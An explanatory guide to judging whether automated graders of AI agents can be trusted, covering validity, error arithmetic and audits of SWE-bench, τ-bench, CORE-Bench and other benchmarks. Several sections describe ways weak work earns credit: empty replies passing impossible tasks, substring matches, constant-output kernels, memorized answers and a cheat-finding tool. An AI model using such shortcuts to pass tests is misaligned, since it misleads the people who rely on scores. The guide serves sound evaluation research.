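# How to judge whether an automated grader can be trusted: a checklist for fairness, shortcuts and learned habits

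## What an automated grader's score claims

An automated grader is code or a model that decides whether an AI system's work passes a test. Companies use graders because AI systems produce work far faster than people can read it, and a new version of a product may go through thousands of tests before release. The scores are used in public leaderboards, purchasing decisions and often training, where a system learns to produce whatever the grader rewards.

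Older tests were easy to grade. A multiple-choice question, for example, has one right letter, which a line of code can check. It is harder to grade agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps. An agent might produce a repaired program, an edited website or a changed booking. Good work can take many forms, so somebody has to decide beforehand how a machine will recognise it.

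### The parts of a test

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sets out a standard set of terms. A task is one test item, consisting of instructions, an environment to work in and a criterion of success. An attempt (Anthropic's word is "trial") is one run of the system at one task. The transcript is the full record of that attempt, including every message, tool call and result. The outcome is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. For example, if an agent finishes by telling a customer that it has booked a flight, the transcript records that message, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

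The grader is whatever turns the work into a score. It may examine the transcript, the outcome or both. One task can have several graders, with a rule for combining their results. A model becomes an agent only inside a scaffold, the program that passes it messages and carries out its tool calls, so the score always reflects the model and scaffold together.

Language models give different outputs from one run to the next, so evaluators repeat attempts, and the score depends on how they combine the results. The plain pass rate is the share of all attempts that pass. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% pass rate on a task will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

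### Kinds of grader

The simplest grader compares strings, checking whether the agent's reply equals or contains a stored answer. If the grader requires an exact match, it will reject "twelve" when the stored answer is "12". If it accepts any reply that contains the answer, an agent can pass by listing every candidate or by saying that the right answer is wrong.

For programs, the usual grader is a set of unit tests, which run the submitted code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Often these are hidden tests, which the system cannot see while it works. They cover only the inputs their author thought of. Fuzz testing instead generates inputs automatically, and end-to-end testing tests a whole user workflow.

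A state check inspects the environment after the attempt, such as the rows in a database or the files on a disk. It suits agents that act on the world because its result doesn't depend on what the agent reports having done. Its author has to list every end state that a correct attempt could reach and also check that the agent changed nothing it should have left alone.

When good answers vary too much for code to check, developers use a language-model judge, which grades the work against a written rubric. It can handle free text and nuance, but its verdict can change between runs, and developers need verdicts from human graders to tell how accurate it is. Human graders are slow and expensive, and they disagree when the task is vague. Anthropic considers a task well written if two experts in the field, working separately, would reach the same verdict.

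Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible, using a language model where code is not enough, and using people sparingly to check the other two. It also advises grading what the agent produced rather than the steps it took, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee.

### From the score back to the behaviour

A pass rate of 62% on a set of customer-support tasks means that the grader passed the agent on 62% of them. A manager who reads it wants to know how the agent will treat customers, which is the target behaviour, or what users rely on the agent to do. To judge that from the pass rate, the manager has to infer first that the agent did the tasks it passed, and then that its success at the tasks means it can do the job.

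*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives one condition for each inference. Task validity means that a system can solve the task if and only if it has the capability the test is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader passes a system if and only if the system did the task.

Each "if and only if" combines two requirements. Task validity requires that a capable system be able to succeed, which rules out tasks with missing information or broken tools. It also requires that an incapable system not succeed, which rules out shortcuts (ways to earn credit without doing what the task was meant to require). Outcome validity requires the grader to pass work that does the task and fail work that doesn't. Rejecting work that does the task is a false fail, and accepting work that doesn't is a false pass.

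No real test strictly meets these conditions, because capable systems sometimes make mistakes and incapable ones sometimes guess right. The conditions still help locate a fault, though they are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. In τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible because the customer wants a ticket change that the rules forbid. The grader passes an attempt at one of these tasks if the database is unchanged at the end. Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that returned empty replies, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

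They use this case to illustrate a failure of task validity, but later list it in their findings under the checks for outcome validity. Both readings are defensible. If the task is to leave the booking alone, the empty agent did it, and the task is a poor measure of skill. The grader was wrong to pass the agent if the task is to recognize that the rules forbid the change and refuse it. Someone has to write down what counts as doing the task before anyone can tell whether the task or the grader is at fault.

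Zhu and colleagues built the Agentic Benchmark Checklist around these two conditions. They drew on 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI companies had used between January 2024 and March 2025 or that had won awards at academic conferences. They also used published reports of faults in such benchmarks, established practice in fields such as software testing, and their own experience of building benchmarks. They then applied the checklist to ten of the 17. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten fell short in how they reported their results. The ten were popular benchmarks with open code, so the counts describe tests that people relied on at the time and can't be generalized to all benchmarks. Some of the ten may also have changed since.

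### The arithmetic of an imperfect grader

Four quantities connect the reported score to the truth. Let p be the share of a system's work that is truly good, s the share of good work that the grader passes, and f the share of bad work that the grader passes. The reported pass rate q is then

q = p × s + (1 − p) × f

The first term counts the deserved passes and the second the false passes. Take a system with p = 0.60 and a grader with s = 0.90 and f = 0.20. Out of 100 attempts:

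| | Passed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good work | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Bad work | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

Of the grader's 62 passes, 8 are wrong, and of its 38 fails, 6 are wrong. These errors nearly cancel in the total, so the reported score is 62% against a true figure of 60%, and anyone who compared only the two totals would call the grader accurate. The individual errors still matter to a developer who studies the failures to find out what to fix, and to a training process that rewards each pass.

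The formula was used in medicine before it was applied to AI graders, to relate the share of people who test positive for a disease to the share who have it. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it in that setting from a test's sensitivity (s) and specificity (1 − f). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges and work out when the score is too high or too low. An imperfect grader's score equals the truth only at p = f / (f + 1 − s), which is 0.67 with the values above. Systems below that point get scores that are too high, and systems above it get scores that are too low.

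The grader also understates differences. As p rises from 0 to 1, q rises only from f to s, here from 0.20 to 0.90. A system with no good work would therefore still score 20%, and a real improvement of 10 points would appear as 7.

Real graders can have error rates this large. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of measurements on graders used in training, cites a language-model grader that made 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. If these figures are rates, f is about 0.34 and s about 0.84, somewhat worse than the invented grader. Other graders reject right answers more often than they accept wrong ones. The same synthesis cites a test of AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones, though the wrong answers were artificial corruptions. The break-even point for a grader like that is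 about 0.05, so nearly every system would look worse than it is.

If s and f are known and s is larger than f, a reader can recover the true pass rate with p = (q − f) / (s − f). For the example, this gives (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.60, the true value. To estimate s and f, somebody has to grade a sample by hand and compare the results with the automated grader's verdicts. For a judge with s = 0.9 and f = 0.3 and a reported pass rate of 0.3, Lee and colleagues calculate that narrowing the confidence interval for p to under 10 points takes about 200 hand-graded examples, even when the test is very large.

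### When the errors differ between systems

The value of f depends as much on the kind of bad work the grader receives as on the grader itself. Suppose a second system does good work only half the time, so p = 0.50, but has found shortcuts that get half of its bad work passed. With s = 0.90 as before and f = 0.50, it gets 45 deserved passes and 25 false ones per 100 pieces of work, a score of 70%. It ranks first, eight points ahead of the first system, even though the first system's rate of good work is ten points higher.

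The backward formula does not correct the ranking if the evaluator measured f only on the first system. Using f = 0.20 for the second system gives (0.70 − 0.20) / 0.70, or about 0.71, which is further from the truth than the raw score. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) distinguishes a calibration shared by all the models being compared from a separate calibration for each, and finds that published work routinely treats a judge's uncorrected scores as the quality of the model.

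The effect also appears on real leaderboards, in a milder form. On SWE-bench Verified, coding agents repair reported faults in public software and are graded with unit tests. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rechecked the passing work of the top 30 agents with stronger tests. These rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passes, with a range from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents, and the differences were larger than chance would produce. Neighbours on the leaderboard are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, and correcting the verdicts reversed 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs. Deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the order of close neighbours was already noise. The correction mattered more at the top, where the group of agents that could not be distinguished from the leader shrank from 23 to five.

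False fails can also distort a comparison. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) traced a large case to a grader that often did not run. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking, had tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks under two scaffolds, one written for the benchmark and one for general use. On the 41 tasks that involve looking up or changing something in the database, models scored 13 points lower under the general scaffold. The benchmark computes a grade only when a conversation formally ends, and agents using the general scaffold often signed off without formally ending it. The grader ran on 98% of the attempts under the specialised scaffold and 51% under the general one, and the pipeline recorded the rest as failures.

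Liu graded the missing attempts offline under the benchmark's own rule. The general scaffold's pass rate rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and the gap closed to a tie. Most of that gain came from tasks that pass whenever the database stays untouched, the same rule that rewarded the empty agent, so not all of it reflects good work. On tasks that require a database change, the pass rate rose less, from 0.28 to 0.33, but Liu found the required change among the agent's own actions in every recovered pass on these tasks. HAL's maintainers reproduced the finding and added a warning to the leaderboard. The error was in the code that applied τ-bench's tasks and rules, so even a careful reading of the tasks and rules could not have revealed it.

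### An example to audit: the refund desk

An invented test for a customer-support agent at an online shop has 100 tasks, each with a customer who asks for a refund. Under the shop's policy, a refund is due in 60 of them, and the agent must decline in the other 40. The agent can read the policy, look up the order, issue a refund and write to the customer. When the attempt ends, the grader checks only whether the refund database matches the expected state, which is the right refund in the 60 tasks and no refund in the 40.

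The target behaviour is that customers who are owed money receive it and the others get a correct, understandable refusal. The test is respectably designed. It includes cases where the agent should act and cases where it should not, as Anthropic advises, and its grader is cheap to run, repeatable and unaffected by what the agent merely claims. But it checks less than Anthropic's own sketch of a refund test, which also uses a language model to judge the agent's empathy, the clarity of its explanation and its use of the policy. That sketch also includes checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund under a limit and sent a confirmation. A team in a hurry might well leave all of that out and keep only the database check.

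### The questions to ask

Several groups have published lists for this kind of audit, for different readers. Zhu and colleagues wrote theirs for people who build or use benchmarks. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* presents it as 43 items on outcome validity, task validity and reporting. The reporting items include the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. Anthropic's guide gives product teams a sequence of steps for building tests of their own agents. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat the audit as a security problem in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*. Their Agent-Eval Checklist has 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups, for benchmark designers to answer during and after development. It accompanies BenchJack, a tool that searches benchmarks for ways to cheat.

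For someone who has a score in hand and must decide whether to trust it, the questions come down to these:

1. Can a competent worker complete the task as written?
2. Does weak or empty work earn full credit?
3. Can the system look up the answer or alter the score?
4. If the grader is a language model, how closely do its verdicts match those of careful people?
5. Does a pass mean what users need it to mean?
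6. What habit would a system learn by maximizing the score, and would that habit spread to other work?

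## Can a competent worker complete the task as written?

The first check is whether a competent worker with exactly what the agent has could do the task and pass. If the grader would reject that person's good work, it would also reject a good agent's, and the score will include false fails.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, write the relation between a task and its tests as nested sets of behaviour:

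B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G)

A reference solution, which is a known correct piece of work, must do everything the instructions require, but it also contains choices that the instructions left open, such as the name of a function. If the tests check one of those choices, they will fail anyone who chose differently. Yao and colleagues assume that tests check only what the instructions require, since they are looking for bad work that passes. OpenAI found many tasks that violate this assumption in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, two of the five benchmarks that Yao and colleagues examine.

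Each task in SWE-bench, the 2023 collection from which SWE-bench Verified comes, starts from a real repair to public software. A user reported a fault (an "issue"), and a developer submitted a change to fix it (a "pull request"), together with new tests. The agent receives the report and the code from before the repair. The developer's tests serve as the hidden tests, but the developer wrote them to confirm one repair and had no reason to make them accept every other repair that would have worked.

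### How graders fail good work

Some tests require a detail that the instructions never mention. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of a program. In the task pylint-4551, a user asks for the diagrams to show type hints, the notes in which programmers state what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who added this feature wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by name. If an agent gives its function any other name, the import fails and none of the tests in that file run, however good the agent's diagrams are.

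A task from the web framework Django is harsher, because an agent can fail it by following the existing code. In django-16667, a date-picking widget crashes when somebody submits a very large year, month or day. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, point out that the hidden test requires the repaired widget to return exactly the string "0-0-0", which does not appear in the bug report. For other invalid dates, the widget already returns whatever the user submitted, so a repair that does the same here stops the crash but fails the test.

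Other tests check work that the instructions don't ask for. The task sympy-18199 concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function in a mathematics library that solves xⁿ = a mod p. It looks for numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. The instructions describe only one issue, which is that the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p. The original pull request fixed this issue and two others, and it also made the function work when p is not prime. The tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

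Tests that don't come from old pull requests can have the same fault. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, which found that a task might require a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location.

Instructions can also be wrong about what the grader requires, in which case an agent does better by ignoring them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports a task from the OpenLibrary project whose description specifies a single space where the hidden test requires two. METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, had tasks whose instructions gave a lower target score than the grader required.

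When answers are numerical, the grader also has to allow for rounding and random variation. CORE-Bench is a benchmark in which agents rerun the code behind scientific papers and answer questions about the results. Its builders ran each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next result 95% of the time. With three runs, the standard formula puts the limits about five standard deviations either side of the mean. But if all three runs give the same result, the standard deviation is zero, so the range is a single point and the grader rejects an answer that differs only in a late decimal place. Anthropic mentions an agent that lost credit for "96.12" because the grader required "96.124991…".

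Finally, the environment can be broken. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research group Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines. Typical causes are tests that need network access and software versions that conflict. A model's score will also drop if its provider returns an error or cuts an answer short and the evaluation software records this as a wrong answer. The fault Liu traced in τ-bench, where the grader never ran on half of the attempts, is similar.

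### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench. Three expert engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. By February 2026 progress on those 500 had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

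OpenAI reviewed the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem separately, and another team checked every fault that any of them reported. They found material faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests insisted on a particular implementation, which OpenAI calls narrow. In 18.8%, the tests checked functionality missing from the description, which it calls wide. Another 5.1% had assorted other faults.

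The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model found difficult, which are more likely to be faulty. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and the 362 problems outside that group could include more. If all 82 were impossible, no model could honestly score above 83.6%, so part of the slowdown would be due to this ceiling and have little to do with the models.

An earlier estimate was much lower. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) inspected 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading agents could solve. They judged 14 of the 40 invalid and, by extrapolation, estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was invalid. They described their standard as deliberately strict, to give an upper bound. But they extended the estimate only to problems that at most two of the five agents had solved, and a task can be unfair even if some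 agents solve it.

Aggarwal and Hu used two language models to review all 500 problems. Each model read the instructions and the tests, then rated from 1 to 4 how far the tests went beyond what the instructions specified. A problem was flagged if both models rated it at least 3. On tasks that earlier evidence had classified as fair or unfair, this method caught 89% of the unfair ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. It then flagged 117 of the 500 problems, or 23%. The 30 highest-scoring agents on the public leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged problems and 88% of the rest.

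Low scores on the flagged problems don't prove that the rejected work was good, since those problems might be harder. So Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the flagged tests and regraded 2,186 failed repairs, of which 61% passed. But looser tests also let more bad work through. When they applied the same loosening to tasks that neither reviewer had flagged, 29% of the failed repairs passed, which suggests the size of this effect. The true share of good work among the rejected repairs is therefore probably below 61%. If every newly passing repair counted, each of the 30 agents would gain between 33 and 60 problems, or up to 12 percentage points.

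### SWE-Bench Pro, and how models pass broken tasks

In February OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, built by the data company Scale AI. Its builders had tried to prevent these faults. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, human experts rewrote each task as a problem statement and a list of requirements and, where necessary, added the names that the tests rely on. They also checked whether the tests were relevant and gave the same results on each run.

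Within eight months, the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes a second audit. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. Each then went through two reviews. In one, AI agents that could run the code investigated the task several times and a researcher made the final judgment, which resulted in 200 tasks being judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and together identified 249, or 34.1%. Where the agents had named a kind of fault, the engineers' judgments overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

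Both counts miss any broken task that the first filter let through. Aggarwal and Hu instead rated all 731 tasks and flagged 35%. They looked only for tests that are too strict, while OpenAI's 30% also includes misleading instructions and tests that are too lenient, so the two similar figures don't confirm each other.

A model can score above 70% on a benchmark where 30% of tasks are broken, partly because "broken" includes faults that make a task easier as well as faults that make it harder. Tests with low coverage make a task easier because they check only part of what the instructions require, so an incomplete repair can pass. The engineers named low coverage as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%.

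Low-coverage tasks don't fully explain the best model's score of 80.3%. By the engineers' figures, a model that passed every sound task (65.9% of the benchmark) and every low-coverage task (another 9.4%) would score 75.3%, which is 5 points lower. By the agents' figures, the gap is 3.6 points. The best model must therefore have passed at least 26 to 37 tasks that the reviewers considered broken for some other reason, and more if it failed any of the sound ones.

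Some of these passes come from good guesses. Aggarwal and Hu examined the four supposedly fair tasks that their reviewers had flagged and found that each test did require an unstated choice, such as the exact wording of an error message or a fixed order for a list. Nearly all the leading agents had made the expected choice anyway. An unfair task may do little harm in practice if most competent people would pick the same option. Agents can also pass by copying the fix from the project's later history when the environment still contains it.

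Another route is contamination, where the test items or their answers were in the model's training data. SWE-bench tasks are especially exposed because the reports, repairs and discussion around them are all public. OpenAI noticed the problem when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the audit had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, django-14725, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the instructions don't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2, and concluded that the model should implement it because hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

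OpenAI then searched for contamination more widely. For each SWE-bench Verified task, it gave GPT-5 the task's identifier, description, reference solution and tests. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns to find out what they had memorized about the task. Another model graded how much new, task-specific information each reply contained. Because GPT-5's questions could have given the answer away, OpenAI also checked the strongest cases for hints.

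All three models reproduced details of at least some tasks from memory. GPT-5.2 reproduced the reference solution for a Django login fault from a snippet of the bug report. Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function for a repair to an astronomy library and quoted a code comment exactly. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and repair when given only the task's identifier. These examples show contamination in every model tested, but they don't show how much it raises scores, because OpenAI did not say how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete reference solution.

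Contamination matters more when a test is unfair. A skilled model can pass a fair task without having seen the answer, but skill is not enough on the `edit_only` task, where a model that has memorized the release notes passes and an equally skilled one fails. Comparing models on such tasks can rank them by what was in their training data.

### CORE-Bench and the choice of scaffold

In late 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% on CORE-Bench. Within about a week, the same model's score was 95%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the team's account of the correction, credits Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini with finding the faults, which the team then verified.

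Nine tasks were themselves faulty. In eight, the grader rejected good answers, either because its numerical range was too tight or because the question had more than one valid reading. The ninth was impossible because its code tried to download a dataset from a link that no longer worked. After the team graded the eight by hand and removed the ninth, the score rose from 78% to 95%.

The larger part of the gain, from 42% to 78%, came from the scaffold. The team had run every model in CORE-Agent, a scaffold of its own, so that the comparison would be even. Carlini ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. The scores below come from before the corrections to the grading:

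| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | almost 10 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

The older Opus 4.1 beats Opus 4.5 by nine points under CORE-Agent but loses to it by more than 30 under Claude Code. The team does not know why, but suggests that the newer models may be better tuned to Claude Code or that instructions that helped weaker models now hurt performance. Either way, giving every model the same scaffold did not make the comparison neutral. The 95% score also isn't directly comparable with the other models' scores, because the hand grading covered Opus 4.5's answers.

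Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found a similar effect on SWE-bench Verified, where changing only the scaffold moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. The scaffold had a larger effect than any other setup choice. Brand and Denain had earlier noticed one reason for this. Some models often cannot call the tools that a scaffold provides, so the attempt fails regardless of whether the model could repair the fault.

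The fair choice of scaffold depends on what the score is for. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and a leading commercial one for finding out what the best systems can do. A buyer should look for a score measured with the scaffold that the buyer's own product will use.

CORE-Bench also shows why faults of this kind stay hidden for so long. When the team built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%, and almost every failure was the agent's fault. If 10% of tasks are impossible, they account for one in eight of the failures a developer looks at when an agent scores 20%, but half of them when it scores 80%, even though the grader has not changed.

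### Tests to run

The least expensive check applies Anthropic's two-expert standard and needs no agent. Two experts read the instructions, without seeing the hidden tests or each other's notes, and mark the same handful of submissions as pass or fail. If they disagree, the instructions or the success criterion needs rewriting. If they agree with each other but not with the grader, the grader is probably wrong. Anthropic also asks whether the experts could pass the task themselves. Experts might well disagree about one case Anthropic describes, in which Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, and the grader failed it. Someone has to decide whether using a loophole counts as success before the score on that task means anything.

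Agreement among experts is not sufficient, since three experts reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified and unfair problems remained. Aggarwal and Hu gave their language-model reviewers a more thorough method. The reviewer lists everything the tests require and marks each item as stated in the instructions, settled by convention or existing code, or left open. For each open item, the reviewer then describes a correct solution that would fail. In the pylint task this takes a minute, because the function's name is left open and a correct solution that uses another name fails. When the researchers replaced these steps with a single paragraph that only named the four scores, the reviewers caught 72% of unfair tasks, down from 81%.

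The evaluator should next run the reference solution through the grader in the real environment. A pass proves that the task is possible and that the grader accepts at least one correct answer. The run also exposes missing software, dead links and tests that need a network connection. Links die and software versions change, so the evaluator should repeat the run periodically. However, it doesn't detect tests that are too narrow. The reference solution for the pylint task, for example, passes because it contains `get_annotation`.

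To find a narrow test, someone has to submit a correct solution built differently from the reference. The best person to write it is someone who has read only what the agent reads. If the solution fails, someone has to compare it with the instructions to tell whether the test is too strict or the solution is wrong. If many agents have already attempted the task, their solutions can be used instead. As examples of fair tasks, Aggarwal and Hu used ones that at least 90% of the leading agents had solved with repairs that differed substantially from one another.

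If the test is too strict, the evaluator can loosen it or add the missing requirement to the instructions. Adding the requirement is safer for the grader but can give away part of the solution. After loosening a test, the evaluator should also run known bad work through it, because some of it may now pass.

Repeated attempts can help identify tasks that may be broken. If an agent's true chance of passing a task is r, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. With r = 0.03 and n = 100, that is about 5%. A hundred straight failures are therefore good evidence that the agent passes less than 3% of the time, while ten straight failures are still compatible with a pass rate of 25%. Anthropic considers zero passes in many attempts by a leading model to be more often a sign of a broken task than of an incapable agent. Such a result is a reason to inspect the task, though some tasks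 will turn out to be merely hard. An occasional pass doesn't establish that a task is sound, as GPT-5.2's 31 successes show.

The last check is to read a sample of failures. For each one, the reader looks through the transcript for the point where the agent went wrong. If there isn't one, the grader or the environment probably caused the failure. Even a small sample can reveal a serious fault. If one failure in ten is undeserved, a random sample of 20 will include at least one undeserved failure 88% of the time. Reading failures also catches faults that no one thought to look for, such as a grader that never examined some of the attempts.

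### When the real work is ambiguous

One objection is that users often write vague requests, and a good employee works out what they mean. Brand and Denain observe that SWE-bench Verified is a biased sample of programming because its problems were chosen for their clear descriptions and well-defined solutions. Scale Labs lists the removal of ambiguous problems among the weaknesses of earlier benchmarks. An evaluator who removed all ambiguity would no longer measure the ability to interpret unclear requests, which customers pay for.

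But a competent worker can sometimes work out a missing detail. If a request doesn't say how to format a date, and every other date in the program has the same format, a competent worker will find that format and follow it, and a test may fairly check for it. No worker could have worked out the name `get_annotation`, or that the widget should return "0-0-0", by studying the project. OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to each project's code so that they could distinguish details that nearby code settles from details that nothing settles. The evaluator can keep the first kind of ambiguity and remove the second.

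The instructions can also stay vague if the grader is more flexible. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* gives agents requests that read like messages from a colleague. An AI agent then follows expert-written recipes to write tests that fit each submitted solution, so a function may have any name as long as the program behaves correctly. This makes grading harder, and the evaluator then has to measure the grader's own mistakes.

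Some details can come only from the customer. In the projects from which SWE-bench takes its tasks, programmers settled many such points in long discussions with the software's maintainers. The benchmark includes only the opening message and the final tests, and the agent has nobody to ask. A hidden requirement is therefore hard to defend as realistic, because a programmer on the real project could have asked about it.

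The grader has to give credit for asking a clarifying question when that is the right response. Suppose a customer at the refund desk has two recent orders that both contain headphones, and the policy allows a refund for only one of them. The customer writes, "I'd like my money back for the headphones." A careful agent asks which pair. If the simulated customer has no answer prepared, the attempt ends without a refund and the database check records a failure. An agent that picks whichever order qualifies passes every time, even when the customer meant the other one. The task is fair only if the simulated customer can answer the question and the expected result follows from that answer.

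## Does weak or empty work earn full credit?

A grader that passed every submission would accept the reference solution and every correct alternative, so the checks in the previous section would reveal few problems. To find false passes, someone has to submit work that should fail. When such work passes, the grader is usually checking for a sign of success that bad work can also produce.

### Matching text

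WebArena is a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on a web agent, reports that 176 of the benchmark's tasks only require the reply to include certain text, while 45 require an exact match. If the required text for a question about a ticket is "refundable", for example, the reply "non-refundable" passes the first kind of check because it contains that text.

Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that outputs all the data, to see how much listing every possible answer would raise its τ-bench score. It scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks. The agent with empty replies scored 38% and 6%, so the extra text added only 2 and 3.6 percentage points.

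In 2025 they estimated that loose grading on WebArena overstated success by 1.4% to 5.2%. In one place they attribute the higher figure to string matching, and in another to string matching together with a language-model judge that accepted empty replies. The estimate applies to the original benchmark. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes a later, repaired version, WebArena Verified, which has revised instructions, corrected stored answers and new checks.

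Text matching can be made stricter without a language model. *TimeWarp* (2026), another web benchmark, matches only whole words, so "10" no longer matches inside "100". Its tasks can also list text that the reply must not contain. The ticket question needs this second rule because the hyphen in "non-refundable" makes "refundable" count as a whole word.

### Doing nothing and guessing

The do-nothing baseline is the score a system gets by submitting an empty answer or taking no action. On τ-bench's airline tasks, it is 38%. Requiring several successes in a row does not lower this baseline, because an agent that does nothing passes the same tasks every time.

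The weakness reported in τ-bench in 2025 also exists in its successor, τ²-bench. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) examined 146 of τ²-bench's airline and banking tasks and found 23 airline tasks that give full marks to an empty run. The reference solution for these tasks leaves the database unchanged, and the grader doesn't check the agent's messages for any particular information.

Subtracting the baseline from an agent's score does not correct for this, because an agent that acts can fail tasks that a do-nothing agent passes. It is better to report pass rates for the two groups of tasks separately. On the refund desk, an agent that does nothing passes the 40 tasks where no refund is due, and an agent that pays the right amount to everyone who asks passes the other 60. An overall score of 62% is therefore only two points above the better of these two baselines. Separate pass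 rates make it clear that neither baseline agent is competent, because each scores 100% on one group and 0% on the other.

An agent can also pass by luck. *CogArena* (2026), which tests agents on behavioural experiments, measures this by running each task ten times with a script that presses random valid keys. After an early run, its developers tightened two checks, replaced one and dropped another because random key presses passed them too easily.

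A random agent can give too low a baseline, however. In *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026), a benchmark of memory in robot control, random actions scored zero on 89 of 90 tasks. But a robot that moves competently and remembers nothing will sometimes choose the right object by chance. On seven tasks, the robot must choose among k candidates, and guessing succeeds 1/k of the time. The benchmark's reference system succeeded in 33 of 140 attempts at these tasks (24%), but guessing would average about 35 successes, so this pass rate is no evidence of memory.

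### Tests that never reach the error

In the SWE-bench task seaborn-3010, a curve-fitting function must handle missing values in its inputs, x and y. The original test removes values from both inputs in the same rows. An IBM agent submitted a repair that drops the missing values from each input separately, then raises an error if their lengths differ. The lengths always match in the test, so the repair passes, but it fails when only x has a missing value.

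Random inputs can miss errors too. KernelBench tests models on writing GPU kernels (small programs for graphics processors) and compares each kernel's output with a reference on random numbers. One of its functions, relu(x − 2), subtracts 2 from each number and replaces negative results with zero. If every x is between 0 and 1, the right output is always zero, so a kernel that only returns zeros will pass.

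Another function, mean(softmax(x)), returns 1/n for any input of n numbers, because softmax turns them into n shares that add up to 1. A kernel that just returns 1/n therefore gives the right answer every time, so better inputs would not help and the evaluator has to replace the task.

KernelBench also varied only the numbers, leaving the shape of the data and its layout in memory unchanged. To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues took three generated kernels for each task in the benchmark's first level and had OpenAI's o3-mini look for flaws and write tests to expose them. They checked the tests by hand, then ran them on all the kernels an earlier project had generated. The original grader had overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points. This 2025 figure describes one project's kernels and depends on whether a kernel has to handle shapes and layouts that the original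 grader never used.

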